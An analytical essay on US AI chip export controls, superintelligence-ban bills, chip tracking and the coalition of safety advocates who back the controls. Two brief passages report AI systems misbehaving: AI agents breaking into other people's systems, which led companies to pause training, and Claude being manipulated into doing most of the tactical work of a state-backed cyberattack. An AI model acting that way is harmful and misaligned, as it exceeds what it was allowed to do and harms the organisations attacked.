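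A second bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September, is closer to what halt advocates want. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's Senate office, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". Casar said it would also ban "AI building AI", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Export controls would then support a worldwide ban that also applied to American companies.

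Neither bill is close to passing. BillTrack50 listed the moratorium bill in the Senate Commerce Committee that spring, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Associated Press, in Fortune (2026), judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber. The superintelligence bill also faced "long odds", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Both bills will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

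The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections may not help the data-centre moratorium much. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators attacked it in March, when John Fetterman called it "China First" and Mark Warner called it "idiocy". But the Senate has passed a bill, co-sponsored by Warner, that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Warner wants strict export enforcement without a domestic halt, and Congress has been much more willing to vote for that combination than for Sanders's.

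### Offering chips for an agreement

Halt advocates want both the United States and China to stop large training runs. That does not require China to have fewer chips than the United States, so they can offer to relax the controls as part of a deal. Extra chips in a Chinese data centre do little harm if inspectors can see what the data centre is doing. Scher and colleagues would therefore let China buy advanced chips once it accepted monitoring, and they suggest offering other reluctant countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

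This offer would require little of the United States and could be worth a great deal to China. Two million H100-equivalents would roughly double China's compute but be less than a tenth of what Epoch expected Nvidia to produce in 2026.

Lead advocates would lose their main tool by making the same trade. Their strategy depends on the gap in chips, and a sale would narrow that gap for as long as the chips last, even if the treaty collapsed after two years. A collapse would leave halt advocates worse off too, because the race would be closer, but they may think a chance at a halt is worth that risk. Lead advocates would be risking more for a smaller benefit, because they think a lead is the best protection available.

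Some advocates of keeping a lead would still accept a deal to slow down AI development if they could verify it. Sanders's office quotes Amodei as saying in February 2026 that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did so. In September he and Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down, and Amodei's essay that month allowed for a deal with strong verification. But in January Amodei had told lawmakers to cut off exports of advanced chips and other high-tech components to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026).

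The two requests are consistent if the controls are leverage, but a negotiator with leverage still has to offer something. Anthropic writes that a lead would help democracies get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, without saying what the democracies would give in return. They could offer China access to American models, or let Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad. A provider could cut off rented chips the day China broke the agreement, which should reassure lead advocates. Halt advocates could also accept renting if the provider let inspectors check what the chips were running. But Anthropic currently wants to close foreign data centres to Chinese AI developers, and BIS has begun to do so.

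Congress may soon make it harder for any president to offer chips to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which Amodei supports, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes a similar bill, which a House committee approved 42 to 2 in January and which would let Congress block individual licences by joint resolution. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, agreed with a critic who said the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China. A halt advocate who hoped to offer Blackwell chips in a negotiation would want the bill to include an exception for a verified treaty.

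### Why both groups want to track chips

Advocates who want to preserve a lead in AI support chip tracking because it would help officials catch smugglers. Advocates who want a halt support it for that reason and also because chips are easier to follow from the factory than to find later.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements to see where enforcement would fail first. They expect that governments could keep tracking new chips even if dangerous training came to need only a few, because so few companies make them. Finding chips that are already hidden becomes much harder as clusters get smaller, because a small cluster uses less power, employs fewer people and can fit in an ordinary building.

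Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. It identified which companies own 15.7 million of them, but located only 15% of the total in specific data centres. Governments should be able to locate more, because Epoch was looking for large sites and using public sources.

### Locating a chip by its response time

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key inside each chip. A trusted server in a known place then sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. The server measures how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, the server can calculate the greatest possible distance:

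*maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

Suppose an American company has sold chips to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a trusted server in Singapore. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a message from the server to a chip and back would take at least 3 milliseconds. Delays in the network and the chip bring the total to 5 milliseconds.

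Even if the signal had travelled at the speed of light without delay, the chip could be no more than 750 km from Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. So the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

If a busy network delayed the same chip's response to 20 milliseconds, officials could conclude only that the chip was within 3,000 km, which could put it in Malaysia or southern China. They would have to repeat the test or send an inspector. An unplugged chip would not respond at all.

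The method also works badly near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply came back in about a millisecond, and network equipment can easily add more delay than that. Even in the Singapore example, the 750 km circle includes parts of Indonesia as well as Malaysia. Servers in several places would narrow down the location.

A skilled smuggler might extract the chip's secret key and put it in a small device near the server, and the device could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. The test also can't show who is using the chip, so the result for a chip in Kuala Lumpur would be the same if a Chinese company were renting it over the internet.

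### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The Senate later added the act to its version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports.

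In early December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to keep all three measures in the final defence bill. Eastland, relying on unnamed sources, reports that Scott was the last legislator whose approval they needed. Congress had not yet passed the bill at that point, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures will probably become law.

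The Chip Security Act directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad, or monitoring of a company's inventory of them. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and Commerce would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The act's effect depends largely on which tracking methods Commerce accepts. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, lists inspections, sworn statements and signals from the chip itself as permitted methods. Signals are the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September that they were also the cheapest. Sworn statements are only as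 reliable as the people who sign them, so if Commerce accepted one from any buyer, the act would add little to the promises that exporters already collect.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could comply, but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this.

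Nvidia's later behaviour makes Foster's account more believable. The company announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Eastland, the software can show where the chips are for a US government audit. But the policy covers only some customers, and Nvidia can change it.

The act would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before going online.

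### Where the agreement on tracking stops

The Chip Security Act covers chips sent abroad, so it would not apply to chips that American companies keep in the United States. This limit is no problem for lead advocates, who want to know whether China is getting American chips. But a halt would also require American companies to account for their own chips in a way that satisfies Beijing, and Chinese inspectors would have no reason to trust a tracking system that reports only to the Commerce Department.

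Inspectors enforcing a halt would also need to know what the chips were computing. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, assessed 20 technical ways to govern AI chips. Ansari found that the mechanisms an international treaty needs most are the least developed.

Some methods of monitoring how AI chips are used already work if everyone cooperates. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer has used and for how long. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from signals such as a data centre's power use and network traffic, and it was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works when a developer tries to disguise a training run.

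Counting calculations on the chip itself would be harder to avoid, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari describes three designs:

- Engineers could scatter up to 10,000 small security circuits across each chip. Every circuit would have an allowance of computation that ran down as the chip worked. Together they would take up less than 1% of the area of an H100.
- They could put a separate processor in a sealed, tamper-proof case to check everything going into and out of the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but it might slow the chip, and an attacker would have only one thing to defeat.
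- They could adapt the counters that Nvidia already builds into the H100 for debugging. This would cost the least, but a hostile owner could interfere with them most easily.

A count of one chip's operations would not reveal a banned training run. An H100 could use up an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP in about 11 days, by the figures in MIRI's draft. A thousand chips with that allowance could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the draft permits anyone, without any chip exceeding its limit. They could also use the same allowance to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need to know which chips were working together and on what task.

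Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. That total of five and a half to eight years is a long wait for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

The two groups also need protection against different opponents. Lead advocates mostly worry about smugglers and their customers, while a treaty would have to withstand governments that want to cheat. Ansari thinks no chip can be tamper-proof against a government, and recommends hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. Such hardware is useful when inspectors can visit and check it, so it is less useful against smuggling, where they can't get to the chip.

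Work on location checks therefore helps both groups, while most of the work on measuring computation would benefit a treaty. Foster's licensing proposal is meant to stop diverted chips from working, but a government could also use it to enforce a halt at home by withholding chips' licences.

### Sales to allies and other third countries

Lead advocates generally want the United States to sell AI widely to friendly countries, so that buyers there do not turn to Chinese systems.

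Halt advocates want chips monitored even in friendly countries. Scher and colleagues would by default refuse to sell chips to any country outside the treaty. They would probably be most concerned about buyers who attract little attention. Epoch attributed about 3.4 million of the chips it counted to owners other than the big American companies and China. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these owners as a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Lead advocates see these owners as potential customers, but halt advocates would want to rule out a hidden cluster among them.

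The AI Overwatch Act follows the lead advocates' reasoning by treating other countries mainly as routes to China. The White House added provisions that would restrict Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres. These provisions would not target a Malaysian company training its own model. The Chip Security Act is more useful to halt advocates because it would require tracking for advanced chips sent abroad, including those sold to allies.

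Chatham House warns that frequent changes in American policy have made it hard for allies to plan. It advises them not to rely on AI systems they do not control, and sees the growth of national AI projects as a response to this problem. If those projects succeed, lead advocates will have less to offer potential coalition members, and halt advocates will have more suppliers to bring into a treaty.

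### Chipmaking equipment and total output

Both groups want to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China under present conditions. The Match Act would extend American restrictions on these machines. US officials would first negotiate with allies whose companies make them, then apply American controls to companies abroad. The Dutch machine maker ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so the Dutch government has a strong reason to resist.

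Earlier versions of the bill would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing some machines already in China. Legislators softened this, and the companies will instead need American permission, which gives the US government discretion over a restriction that lead advocates wanted it to enforce. Anthropic had wanted the government to close gaps in the servicing rules, because machines that China bought years ago can keep making chips only if someone maintains them.

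The two groups disagree about how many chips the rest of the world should make. A lead grows if Nvidia and TSMC produce more, and Anthropic hopes for a future in which American and allied factories expand. For halt advocates, every new chip adds to what inspectors have to monitor. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's draft and a plan for a "Global Compute Pause Button" include a cap on chip production. They are also the only two that include export controls on chipmaking equipment. The other six do more to monitor chips after they are made than to limit how many are made.

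Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt chip production if they had to, because there are only a few advanced factories and, for now, nobody could build one in secret. They would have governments stop production at any factory whose output inspectors could not track. Advocates who want to preserve the American lead would probably welcome that rule for Huawei's suppliers. They would find it harder to accept for TSMC, since a dispute over inspections could cut off the chips on which the American lead depends.

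Sanders's moratorium bill does not settle this disagreement. It would ban exports of hardware for AI data centres but not of the machines that make chips, so it would do nothing new to stop another country from making its own chips.

### When the controls would end

Anthropic gives no condition for ending the controls. It warns that calling the competition a "race" can falsely suggest a finish line, and describes a continuing contest instead. On that view, the controls could last as long as the contest. Amodei's comments elsewhere suggest that the controls could end if China became more liberal or accepted the standards of the democratic coalition.

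Under MIRI's draft treaty, the controls aimed at China would end when China joined, but the limits on training would remain for everyone. Those limits would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. They cite a 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban to stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. People could argue for years about whether such a consensus existed, and companies waiting to resume would have a strong incentive to say it did.

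The AI Overwatch Act's minimum of 18 months fits the lead advocates' aims better than the halt advocates'. By then Nvidia will probably have better chips to sell in the US, so selling Blackwells to China would narrow the US lead less. Halt advocates care little about a chip's age if it can still train a dangerous model.

If researchers solved alignment, advocates who want to halt frontier AI development could agree to lift the limits on training. Those who want to keep a lead over China would have even more reason to deny it chips, because the Chinese government could then rely on powerful AI to obey it. If China instead became a democracy, Amodei would lose his main reason for the controls, but MIRI would still want inspectors in American and Chinese data centres.

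## Whether the coalition can last

People often support the same rule for different reasons, and such coalitions can last for decades. Lead advocates and halt advocates could keep backing chip controls without ever agreeing on their purpose. A legal theory and an economic theory help explain how this kind of support works and when it is likely to end.

### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Sunstein asked how law can work among people who disagree about basic values. He answered that they often agree on a result and a modest reason for it without trying to settle the deeper question. He called this an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, one person may support a law protecting endangered species because they believe humans owe something to nature, another because they care about stable ecosystems, and a third because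 they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

People keep such agreements going by moving from the abstraction they disagree about to something more specific, as Sunstein (1995) wrote in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. Lead advocates and halt advocates cannot agree on whether the United States should build superintelligence, but they can agree that Nvidia should not sell its best chip in Shenzhen. Sunstein thought people should take up a more ambitious theory only when a case requires it. If he is right, the agreement on chips should hold until the government must make a decision that requires saying what the controls are for.

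Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy, though not to chips. They wanted people worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with people worried about much more powerful AI. They thought such an agreement made sense when a problem was urgent and the underlying dispute was unlikely to end soon. Lead advocates and halt advocates would probably say both conditions apply to chips.

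Stix and Maas also warned that people who never examine their differences may not know where their agreement ends, so it could break down suddenly as AI changes. They saw a second danger in agreeing early on one policy, which may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to prefer another. A longer debate about chips, for instance, might have led both groups to put tracking ahead of bans. In 2021 Stix and Maas were also worried that talk of competition and arms races was shaping how people thought about AI, and the chip controls owe much of their political support to such talk.

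The economist Bruce Yandle took the title of *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) from American laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to shut. Yandle later argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that social regulation lasts when both moral and commercial groups want it. The moral group gives politicians a respectable reason to act, and the commercial group helps pay for the politics.

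Yandle's best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Environmental groups celebrated the rule. Groups tied to dirtier eastern coal also celebrated, because the rule took away much of the advantage of buying cleaner western coal.

This theory only partly fits the chip controls. Most lead advocates and halt advocates are Baptists in Yandle's sense, but Nvidia, which has the most money at stake, opposes the controls. American AI companies are closer to the bootleggers, since the controls hold back their Chinese competitors, though Anthropic has both moral and commercial reasons to support them.

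Yandle noted that bootleggers care about a rule's details more than its principle. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but not a ban on drinking it. An AI company can likewise gain when the government stops its rivals from buying chips, but it would lose from a limit on its own training runs. Commercial support for controls should therefore end roughly at the point where they would begin to halt the company's own training. Anthropic fits the bootlegger role only in part, because it has asked for mandatory safety tests and delayed its own training, though its proposals do not include a cap on compute.

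An incompletely theorised agreement fails when a decision forces people to argue about principles. A coalition of bootleggers and Baptists can fail without any such argument, because the rule stops benefiting its supporters. Possible causes, according to Yandle, include new technology, changes in costs, new information and changes in the institutions that make the rules. For example, the telephone company AT&T had less use for its protected monopoly once computers and satellites created more promising markets that regulators kept it out of. Chip controls could similarly lose their value if developers learned to train the most powerful models on very few chips.

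### The beliefs that hold the coalition together

Both groups believe that superintelligence may be near. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that chip policy should depend on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or reaches a long plateau. If it accelerates, they thought, China would find the technology hard to imitate quickly, so the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain.

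Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) used the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. It argued that AI progress had stalled and that leading models were becoming interchangeable. The Chinese company Zhipu had also built a capable coding model entirely on Chinese chips. If superintelligence was not coming soon, strict controls would mainly shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese companies.

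Support for the controls can depend heavily on whether someone expects superintelligence to arrive before China can make enough chips of its own. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the controls have a benefit of 100 points if it does and none if it arrives later. Suppose they also do 20 points of harm to the United States either way, through lost sales and stronger Chinese competitors. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives in time would value the controls at 60 − 20 = 40 points. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% would value them at 10 − 20 = −10 points and should oppose them. At a 20% chance, the expected benefit equals the harm.

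A halt advocate would count different benefits, such as a better chance of enforcing a treaty, but would make the same kind of calculation. China hawks, by contrast, see value in denying China a military technology even if superintelligence never arrives. If that were worth 30 points to them, they would support the controls at any probability of superintelligence. A long plateau in AI progress could therefore lead most safety advocates to leave the coalition while the hawks stayed.

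Later events have weakened the evidence from Brookings. By the autumn of 2026, AI was speeding up AI research, and companies had paused training because their own agents had broken into other people's systems. The conditional argument from Brookings is still sound, though, and a year or two of slow AI progress would make it persuasive again.

The other shared belief is that compute largely determines who can build superintelligence. If that stopped being true, lead advocates would lose their main means of holding China back, and halt advocates would lose their main means of enforcing a halt. Lead advocates would then probably put more effort into protecting models from theft and copying, while halt advocates would probably turn to limits on research, which MIRI's draft treaty already includes.

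The groups disagree about how hard alignment is, so they react differently to rapid progress in AI. Rapid progress gives both groups more reason to care who has the chips, but it also makes halt advocates more anxious to stop American companies. It therefore strengthens support for the controls while making the groups more likely to argue about what comes after them.

A common opponent has helped keep that argument quiet. Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, and he also complains about AI regulation. In The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip as Huang warns China could seize*, he predicts that China "will win" the AI race because it has cheap energy and a more pragmatic approach to regulation, which he contrasts with the prospect of 50 new regulations from American states. Lead advocates dislike his push to sell chips to China, and halt advocates have at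 least as much reason to dislike his complaints about regulation.

*The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's political position weakened in November 2026, but that Huang's resignation lasted only 11 days and he was facing questions in Congress by the start of December. The pressure is likely to continue. MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, were already investigating Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers and the administration's decisions to license them.

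### The campaigns over H20, B30A and H200 chips

The public fight over chip sales has mostly been between China hawks and industry. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) covered it in January 2025, when the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. The leaders of the House select committee on China, Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi and Republican John Moolenaar, had written to the Commerce Department encouraging it to go ahead. Krishnamoorthi spoke of China's military, its surveillance state and its persecution of the Uyghurs. Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned against "draconian restrictions", and Nvidia agreed with them. Nobody quoted in the article mentioned the danger of losing control of AI.

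Hawks also led the unsuccessful opposition to the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. When the Trump administration allowed its sale again in the summer of 2025, Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to object. Later in July, 20 former officials and policy experts asked Lutnick to reverse the decision, which they said endangered America's economic and military edge in AI. The group included Matt Pottinger, who had written with Amodei in favour of stronger controls.

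The next dispute was about the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. According to The Decoder, the Institute for Progress estimated that it would be more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip and could be a "game changer" for Chinese companies that wanted to train large models. The administration had hinted that it might allow a version 30 to 50% weaker than the original Blackwell, but it blocked the B30A after Nvidia had sent samples to some Chinese customers.

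Anthropic argued against the next sale, of H200 chips, before Trump approved it. In his Senate testimony, Chhabra welcomed the decision to keep Blackwell chips from China. He said the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's and that factories probably made about a hundred times as many of them. He predicted that if AI kept improving, people would come to see looser controls as a mistake on the scale of admitting China to the World Trade Organization.

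Chhabra also described a cyberattack Anthropic had detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The attackers had manipulated Anthropic's Claude into doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. He called this an early sign of what AI would do for armies and spies. He listed misaligned behaviour among the risks of Chinese models, but he did not suggest that American companies should slow down. A China hawk with no interest in AI safety could have given nearly all of this testimony.

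When Trump announced the H200 sales, Sullivan told the *New York Times* that the decision was "nuts". He too objected that the United States was giving away its advantage.

Halt advocates' position on these sales is less clear. MIRI had endorsed the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, but that does not show whether it supported selling the H200 to China. MIRI's reasoning could support either position. More chips in China would bring superintelligence closer, but inspectors could trace a licensed H200 more easily than a smuggled one. A halt advocate who opposed the sales would probably have done so less firmly than Chhabra did.

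By late 2026 the campaign had moved to the annual defence bill. VOA's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as US lawmakers push tougher chip export* reports that Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson and both Democratic leaders in Congress supported tougher legislation. Besides the three measures that legislators later agreed to keep in the bill, Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to some computing that foreign customers rent over the internet. Moolenaar wanted legislators to act quickly and asked Nvidia to appoint leaders who would put national security first.

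Lead advocates and halt advocates seem to have worked separately more than together. Anthropic testified and published policy papers, while MIRI answered government consultations and drafted a treaty. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter suited both groups, but it was about slowing AI, not chip sales.

The advocates' public disputes, such as Tegmark's attack on the entente strategy and Lifland's objections to Amodei's essay, have also been about how fast to build AI. Supporters of the controls have argued about them more sharply with critics such as Zilan Qian than with each other.

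Both groups may have kept quiet about their differences while the controls were under attack because, as Sunstein's theory holds, people can keep an agreement together by not asking what it is for. Another possible reason is that policymakers may treat a divided community as a collection of interest groups, as Stix and Maas suggest. These motives are inferred from the groups' behavior, and the groups may simply have been busy with other things.

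### How much influence either group had

In 2024 one safety advocate who had welcomed the Biden controls warned other advocates online that their goals differed from the government's. The advocate wrote that American policymakers wanted to curb China's technological growth and had no intention of pausing AI. The advocate expected the two groups to split over time, and China to become more likely to see AI as a race.

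People with ties to AI safety had access to the officials who designed the controls. Jason Matheny, who had worked on catastrophic risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, urged Congress in 2020 to coordinate with other countries on restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. He held senior technology posts in the White House in 2021 and 2022. Before joining the National Security Council in 2021, Saif Khan had argued for similar controls at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny founded.

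Safety advocates' access to officials is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because officials who already favour a policy tend to appoint people who can help with it. In public, this circle also argued mostly for keeping democracies ahead. If safety advocates did shape the 2022 rules, they did so with the arguments of people who want to preserve that lead.

Safety advocates may have had more influence on what officials believed about the technology. The historian Chris Miller, quoted by Brookings, attributed the 2022 controls mainly to officials on the National Security Council who had concluded that AI would advance by using better chips. These officials were relying on the scaling laws, which AI researchers had discovered and safety advocates had taken seriously before most people in Washington did. The hawks already had a reason to hold China back, but they needed someone to tell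 them which goods mattered.

Working in Washington may also have influenced AI safety advocates. Some people in the field suspect that colleagues became more hawkish after they started working there. Advocates are less likely to get a hearing in Washington if they say both that AI will be enormously powerful and that there is no urgent need to beat China to it, so they have an incentive to drop the second claim. Nobody has measured this shift, but Chhabra's testimony is what one would expect if it had happened.

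The decisions of 2025 and 2026 suggest that advocates could help the government do what it was already inclined to do, but could not stop a president who wanted to make a sale. Trump approved sales of the H200 within a week of Anthropic's warning. The limits on remote access that Anthropic wanted came 11 months later, once the Treasury and the National Security Council wanted them too. Halt advocates appear to have had even less influence, since the government abandoned the one American rule that MIRI clearly endorsed.

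The 2024 warning was right about what officials wanted. In September 2026 Trump refused to put "brakes" on American AI, and two months later his administration tightened the controls on China. But the writer did not foresee that an administration might also weaken the controls to help American companies. For most of 2025 and early 2026, safety advocates had more reason to object that officials were allowing too many chip sales than that they were too hostile to China.

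All of this limits how much the unity of safety advocates matters. Hawks could keep the controls in place even if lead advocates and halt advocates split, and a president could remove many of the controls even if the two groups stayed united. Their unity probably matters most for the details, such as whether a law requires chips to report their location or leaves room for a treaty.

### What could break it

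The coalition has already been through one situation that could test it, a loosening of the controls. The controls have not yet been secure, and there has been no serious agreement with China that required US concessions, so any judgement about how the coalition would fare in either case is a prediction.

The coalition should hold when a government loosens the controls, because its members can oppose the change without agreeing on deeper questions, and they share an opponent in the companies that want to sell chips. The main risk is that halt advocates lose interest. They have less reason than lead advocates to care about each sale, especially if the buyer is known, and they may decide their time is better spent on a treaty.

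Loosening the controls may also create new support for keeping them loose. Brookings reports that the US government takes 25% of the price of the H200s it allows Nvidia to sell to China. In Yandle's terms, this gives the rule-maker a share in the trade. If sales became large, the government would lose revenue by stopping them. It has collected little so far, because few of the licensed chips seem to have arrived in China.

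Secure controls would strain the coalition more. Suppose Congress passes the defence bill and the AI Overwatch Act bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Chip sellers would have much less to win for a while, and advocates would have time to ask what the controls had been for. The next decisions would be whether American companies should slow down and who would check that they did, and lead advocates and halt advocates disagree on both.

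The two groups would probably drift apart without a formal break. Lead advocates would turn to enforcement and allies, and halt advocates to limits on AI training in the United States. Signs of this appeared in the autumn of 2026, when Congress was moving towards tougher controls and the main argument within AI safety was about how far to slow American AI. That argument is only weak evidence for the prediction, because Amodei's essays and the attention they received may explain it better than the state of the controls does.

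Secure controls would still need monitoring. Yandle observed that bootleggers rely on Baptists to monitor enforcement, and researchers who count smuggled chips already do similar work that suits both groups. When the 18 months ended, Nvidia would presumably lobby to resume sales, and lead advocates and halt advocates might be on the same side again.

An offer from China is the most likely cause of a real split, depending on its terms. Both groups could support a hotline or a promise about military decisions, since neither involves giving up chips. Both would probably object if Trump sold Blackwell chips in return for minerals or farm purchases, because that would loosen the controls further. The groups could split over a deal in which China accepts inspectors and limits on training, and the United States accepts the same limits and lifts its controls.

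Halt advocates would have good reason to support such a deal if they trusted the inspections. Lead advocates would have to decide whether they had wanted the lead for safety or for protection against the Chinese government. Amodei has said he would accept strong verification in principle. Pottinger, whose published case for controls is about China's capacity, would find it harder to agree. American AI companies would also have to give up larger training runs of their own. The lead advocates might therefore split, with some joining the halt advocates and others joining the hawks.

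The deal could also make unexpected allies of Nvidia and halt advocates. Nvidia would welcome the return of its Chinese customers, and halt advocates could supply the moral case for letting it sell to them, as in Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" coalitions. The alliance would probably not last long, because a treaty like MIRI's would ban the largest training runs everywhere, and Nvidia sells the chips for those runs.
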